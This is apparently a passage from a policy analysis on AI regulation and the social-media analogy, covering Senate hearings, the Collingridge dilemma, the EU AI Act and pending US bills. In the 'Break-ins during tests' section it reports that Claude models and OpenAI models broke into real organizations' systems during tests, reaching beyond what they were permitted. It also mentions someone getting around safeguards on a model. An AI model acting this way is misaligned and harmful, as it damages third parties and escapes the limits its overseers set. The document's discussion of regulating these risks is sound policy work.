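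Despite the cost of entry, new companies can rise if an established one funds them. OpenAI dates only from 2015, but Marcus told the senators that it had become "largely beholden to Microsoft", and Booker observed that Google was backing Anthropic, another AI developer. This fits Vestager's picture of disruption coming from inside the existing technology groups, and it means that a competition rule adopted in 2024 was already too late to keep the market as open as the web had once been.

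Waiting to "see what happens," in Durbin's phrase, made some sense when even Twitter's founders did not know what they had built. The public already expects AI to be important, so that excuse no longer applies. But people can know that a technology will be important without knowing what will go wrong with it.

### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Shortly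 before, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Mike Masnick, who wrote about both companies in Techdirt's *Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law* (2026), doesn't think the models went rogue. He thinks they did what their developers had asked, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. He was discussing an appeals court ruling that only a person, never an AI agent, can gain access to a computer under the federal hacking law. The ruling leaves courts to decide which person gained access.

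Whichever description is better, the harm came from the companies' own testing and involved no posts, audience or customers. The laws that senators and commissioners wished they had passed for social media put duties on services that people use, so even an exact copy of them would not have covered these incidents. The AI Act may have a similar gap. In San Francisco, the Commission's speaker presented the law's exclusion of research and development as an advantage.

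Marcus came close to predicting the problem. In 2023 he said that software giving models access to the internet frightened him, and he wanted an outside agency to check such products for cybersecurity risks before release. But that check would come too late if the break-in happened during testing.

Risks of this kind strengthen the case for early action, but that argument depends little on the comparison with social media. Facebook's harms built up over years, which gave Congress time to notice them, but a break-in can do its damage before legislators hear of it, and no later law can undo that damage. This is a version of Coons's point about the stakes. Rules modeled on social media, however, would address the wrong stage of the work.

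The case for a duty to report does carry over from social media to AI. Most of what the public knows about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which chose to publish. With such a duty, outsiders would not have to depend on a company's choice, in this case or in that of Meta's research on teenagers.

### Rival analogies

The senators and witnesses also compared AI with older and more dangerous things, and each comparison pointed to a different kind of rule.

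| Analogy | Who raised it | What it recommends | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Graham, Welch | A license from a specialist agency | Before anyone builds |
| Medicines | Marcus | Proof that benefits outweigh harms | Before wide release |
| Cars | Booker | Several agencies, for safety and pollution | While people use the product |
| Ladders | Graham | Safety standards, and lawsuits if the product fails | Largely after an injury |

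Altman called the nuclear comparison "a great analogy". He wanted licenses only for the most capable systems, and suggested the ability to help create new biological agents as one sign of such a system. Senator Mazie Hirono had trouble imagining a licensing scheme for something so vast, and pointed out that a rule requiring labels on AI-generated images does not need one. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses, where "technology meets society". Her approach suits a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it does not cover a model that a company is still testing and has not yet put to any use.

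Booker's car analogy sets a less strict standard than it seems to. He said that cars still kill tens of thousands of people, so the agencies he admired reduce the danger of a useful product without eliminating it. That may be acceptable for chatbots, but it would be a bad standard for a technology whose worst accident could be very large, which is why Graham compared AI to nuclear reactors. Graham's other comparison, to a ladder, is close to what happened in the Florida case, where the judge treated the chatbot as a product and allowed the family to argue that its design was defective.

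Marcus's comparison with medicines has an advantage he did not mention. A drug company needs permission to begin trials on people as well as to sell the drug, because the trials themselves can hurt someone. Of the four regulatory models, only this one and the nuclear license would involve a regulator before a test like Anthropic's began.

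## Does it follow that governments should act early?

Waiting gives lawmakers time to learn what harm a technology does, but it also lets that harm set in. David Collingridge described this conflict, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and people can still control it, they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

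Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Today everyone knows about these problems, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that technologies also become hard to control for a political reason, because groups with an interest in keeping them gather around them and obstruct controls.

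The lateness argument relies on the second half of the dilemma and mostly leaves out the first. Collingridge himself expected people to make mistakes, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, rather than hurrying or waiting. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake comes to light quickly, does little damage and costs little to undo. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody had the means to monitor air pollution, or a reason to pay for it.

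Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because prediction comes in degrees. Someone forecasting the effects of electric cars in 1990 could draw on decades of experience with ordinary ones. Lawmakers are in a similar position with some kinds of AI. After social media, they have a fair idea of what a chatbot that depends on advertising might do to teenagers. They know much less about what a model might do if it reaches the internet during a test, so an early rule is more likely to work for the chatbot.

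### An illustration with numbers

Some invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a technology causes serious harm, the avoidable harm is 100, and a rule costs 10. A rule adopted now has a 0.5 chance of working, because lawmakers know little. A later rule, adopted only if the harm appears, has a 0.8 chance of working, but by then less of the harm is avoidable.

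| Choice | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 | 5 |
| Wait, with 40 still avoidable | 0.3 × (0.8 × 40 − 10) | 6.6 |
| Wait, with 20 still avoidable | 0.3 × (0.8 × 20 − 10) | 1.8 |

Waiting is better as long as more than about 33 of the original 100 is still avoidable. Social media offers mixed evidence about how much remains avoidable. The experiment on X's feed suggests that late action undoes little, while the Meta settlement suggests that it can still change a good deal. The history offers much less evidence about whether an early rule for AI would work. It doesn't guarantee the later rule's 0.8 either, since FOSTA came late and failed.

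Coons's point about the stakes changes the result more than the comparison with social media does. If all the harm figures are ten times larger and nothing else changes, acting now nets 140 and waiting nets 93, even in the case where waiting had been better. A rule able to prevent so much harm would probably cost more than 10, but it would have to cost several times that for waiting to be better again.

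The table also assumes that lawmakers get only one try. If they can replace an early rule that fails, the second try adds 0.3 × 0.5 × (0.8 × 40 − 10) = 3.3 to the value of acting now in the case where 40 is still avoidable. This brings the total to 8.3, which is higher than the value of waiting. The case for acting early therefore depends largely on whether early rules can be corrected, and critics of early regulation mostly doubt that they can.

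### The risk of overcorrection

Overcorrection means answering a past failure to regulate with rules that are too broad, too early or aimed at the wrong thing. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana warned that Congress might regulate a technology it did not understand. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Durbin was "not sure that we respond quickly and with enough expertise" to meet the challenge. Acting faster can fix the slowness, but it makes the lack of expertise worse.

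Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, published in a Harvard law journal in January 2026, turns this doubt into a general case against laws aimed at particular technologies. Dickinson argues that people have greeted inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT with wonder, then fear, then legislation. Legislators guess where a technology is going and write rules before the questions have settled. The largest companies have the most influence over these rules, which agencies then find too laborious to update. Early rules can therefore lock in early designs and protect companies that already dominate.

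Dickinson cites a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Of two small competitors to the big platforms, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. That is a real drawback, but Mississippi acted twenty years after Facebook started, so the example is weak evidence about early rules. Section 230 would have been a better example, because its long survival suggests that laws can become as entrenched as technologies.

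Dickinson would rely on general law instead, such as the law of fraud and negligence, and the Character.AI and Meta cases lend this some support. But general law mostly works after someone has been hurt. Even Dean Ball, an analyst who is skeptical of regulation and was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, ridiculed relying on it against catastrophes. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, he mocked the idea of suing a terrorist for causing a pandemic.

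Ball worries that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. If he is right, the second try in the illustration may never come. He also pointed out that when the iPhone appeared in 2007, anyone could see that people would soon carry a web browser in their pockets, but it would have been very hard to predict what social media would do. A legislator regulating smartphones early would probably have regulated the wrong things.

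In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (June 2026) gives a different warning. The paper imagines a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company releases a cancer drug, a few patients end up in the hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country goes from almost no rules to rules that experts find incomprehensibly strict.

Ball describes a dispute between the administration and Anthropic. By his account, officials learned that someone had found a way around some of the safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable model, and they told the company to withdraw it. When Anthropic did not, they imposed export controls that barred all foreigners from using the model. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it had to take the model offline everywhere. Ten days later, in the Foundation for American Innovation essay *What Should Be Done* (2026),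 Ball complained that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license.

This is pure overcorrection, but it happened where hardly any rules existed. Officials had no standard to apply and little experience, so they had to improvise. If legislators had passed a modest law in 2024 setting out what a developer must show before releasing a powerful model, both sides might have had a standard to follow. Ball's story supports early rules of that kind at least as much as it counts against them.

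### Narrow rules and disclosure

Supporters of early action can reply that an early rule does not have to be broad or permanent. At the first Senate hearing, Blumenthal wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and admit independent researchers. Lawmakers can impose duties like these without knowing in advance what will go wrong. Suppose, in the illustration, that waiting would leave only 20 of the harm avoidable. A disclosure rule that costs 1 and prevents nothing by itself, but reveals the harm while 40 is still avoidable, would net 5.6. That is slightly better than acting now and about three times as good as waiting without the information.

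Ball accepts some of this. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on powerful AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, according to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*. Between the two bills, he had become impressed with new "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. He now favors measures that he thinks people are unlikely to regret however AI develops. California's experience also counts in favor of a short wait, since a year later the state passed a law that a prominent critic of the first bill could support.

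Other critics think disclosure does too little. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wrote that experience had proven "time and again" that technology companies cannot set their own safety rules. They have a point, because a company can accurately report a danger and carry on as before. Disclosure is a good first rule, but it only helps if lawmakers act on what they learn.

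Not every proposal is narrow and reversible. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. Its supporters have to defend it on the size of the danger, because the history of social media falls far short of justifying a ban.

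### Europe's early start

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The model behind ChatGPT has no single use, so lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before the law passed in 2024. This illustrates the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on. The EU avoided the worst of this problem because its procedures are slow, so the Act was still a bill when ChatGPT came out.

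The EU then postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Most had been due to start that August, but they will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026, so the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The EU is therefore enforcing rules that it added late, while the duties at the center of the original proposal have yet to take effect.

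Critics of early regulation can fairly say that the law needed major repairs, once before it passed and once after. Its defenders can reply that the EU made both repairs, the second before the postponed duties took effect, when a correction is easiest. By Collingridge's standard, that counts in the law's favor. But companies that had prepared for 2026 spent money sooner than they needed to. Vestager's claim that Europe "acted early on" is true of the bill but much less true of the protection, since the job applicants whom the law is supposed to protect will have waited more than six years from the proposal.

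The comparison with social media can't explain why the EU acted, because the Commission had proposed the law two years before senators made the lateness argument popular. The comparison may have helped the law's reputation but did not stop it from being postponed.

### Proposals and votes in Congress

In the United States the argument came before the laws, so it had more chance to affect them. The analogy clearly shaped two proposals that Hawley and Blumenthal made in 2023. One was a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity under Section 230. The other, part of their framework, was an independent body to license the developers of advanced models. Neither proposal became law. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

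The House was not much faster. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some covering AI chatbots. The narrower bills often had support from both parties, but the broader ones, including the Kids Online Safety Act, divided members over enforcement and, as with privacy, over whether federal law should override state law.

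In 2025 the Senate voted on whether to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill, one question where the history of social media mattered. Supporters of the moratorium had put it into the bill, cut its length from ten years to five and tied it to federal broadband money, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*.

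Marsha Blackburn helped negotiate the five-year version of the moratorium on state AI laws, then turned against it and offered the amendment to remove it. She said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, so in her argument Congress's failure on social media was a reason to let the states act on AI. In May 2023, she had told Altman's panel that the country still lacked the foundations of online privacy, according to the committee's transcript.

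This is the most plausible case of the analogy changing a result in Congress, because Blackburn's change of mind broke up the compromise. The analogy does not necessarily explain all 99 votes, since a senator could want to protect the powers of the states without thinking about social media. The vote also had a modest effect, because it created no rule for AI and only left the states free to make their own.

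Supporters of the moratorium drew the opposite lesson from the internet's history. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* credited permissive rules with much of the internet's rise and argued that conflicting state rules burdened experimentation. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, by contrast, asked why anyone would stop the states from acting when Congress seemed unable to pass meaningful consumer protections.

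### What the states did

States went on passing laws after the vote. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors to take breaks. The reminders in particular look like a remedy first meant for social media, so the analogy plausibly affected what the law contains. It is harder to say whether the analogy is why the law passed, because families were already blaming chatbots for their children's deaths, and that would have been reason enough to pass it.

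California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws are close to the modest early rules that some critics can accept, and they resemble the access to information that Coons wanted from social media companies. This doesn't prove that the social media analogy influenced the laws, since transparency is a common first step in regulating any industry that outsiders don't understand.

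Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would have overridden some of these laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that the draft could displace the three states' laws on frontier developers but would not affect their laws on companion chatbots. If so, the draft would have put at risk the state rules that deal with newer dangers, while preserving those most like social media regulation.

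### The bills pending in December 2026

By December, the override of state laws was gone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which would displace stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

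| Proposal | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

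The MONITOR Act revives the licensing idea that Graham, Hawley and Blumenthal took up in 2023. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, which would at least answer Ball's complaint that nobody knows the requirements.

The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from the social media model. Its evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. These provisions address dangers like the 2026 break-ins, and the advocacy groups' letter to the Senate also gave that summer's incidents as the reason to act. The incidents explain the strength of these bills better than the social media comparison does, since senators had been making that comparison for three years without passing a general AI law.

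Any of the bills would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to push the new Congress toward lighter rules. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, more than five years after Coons's warning.
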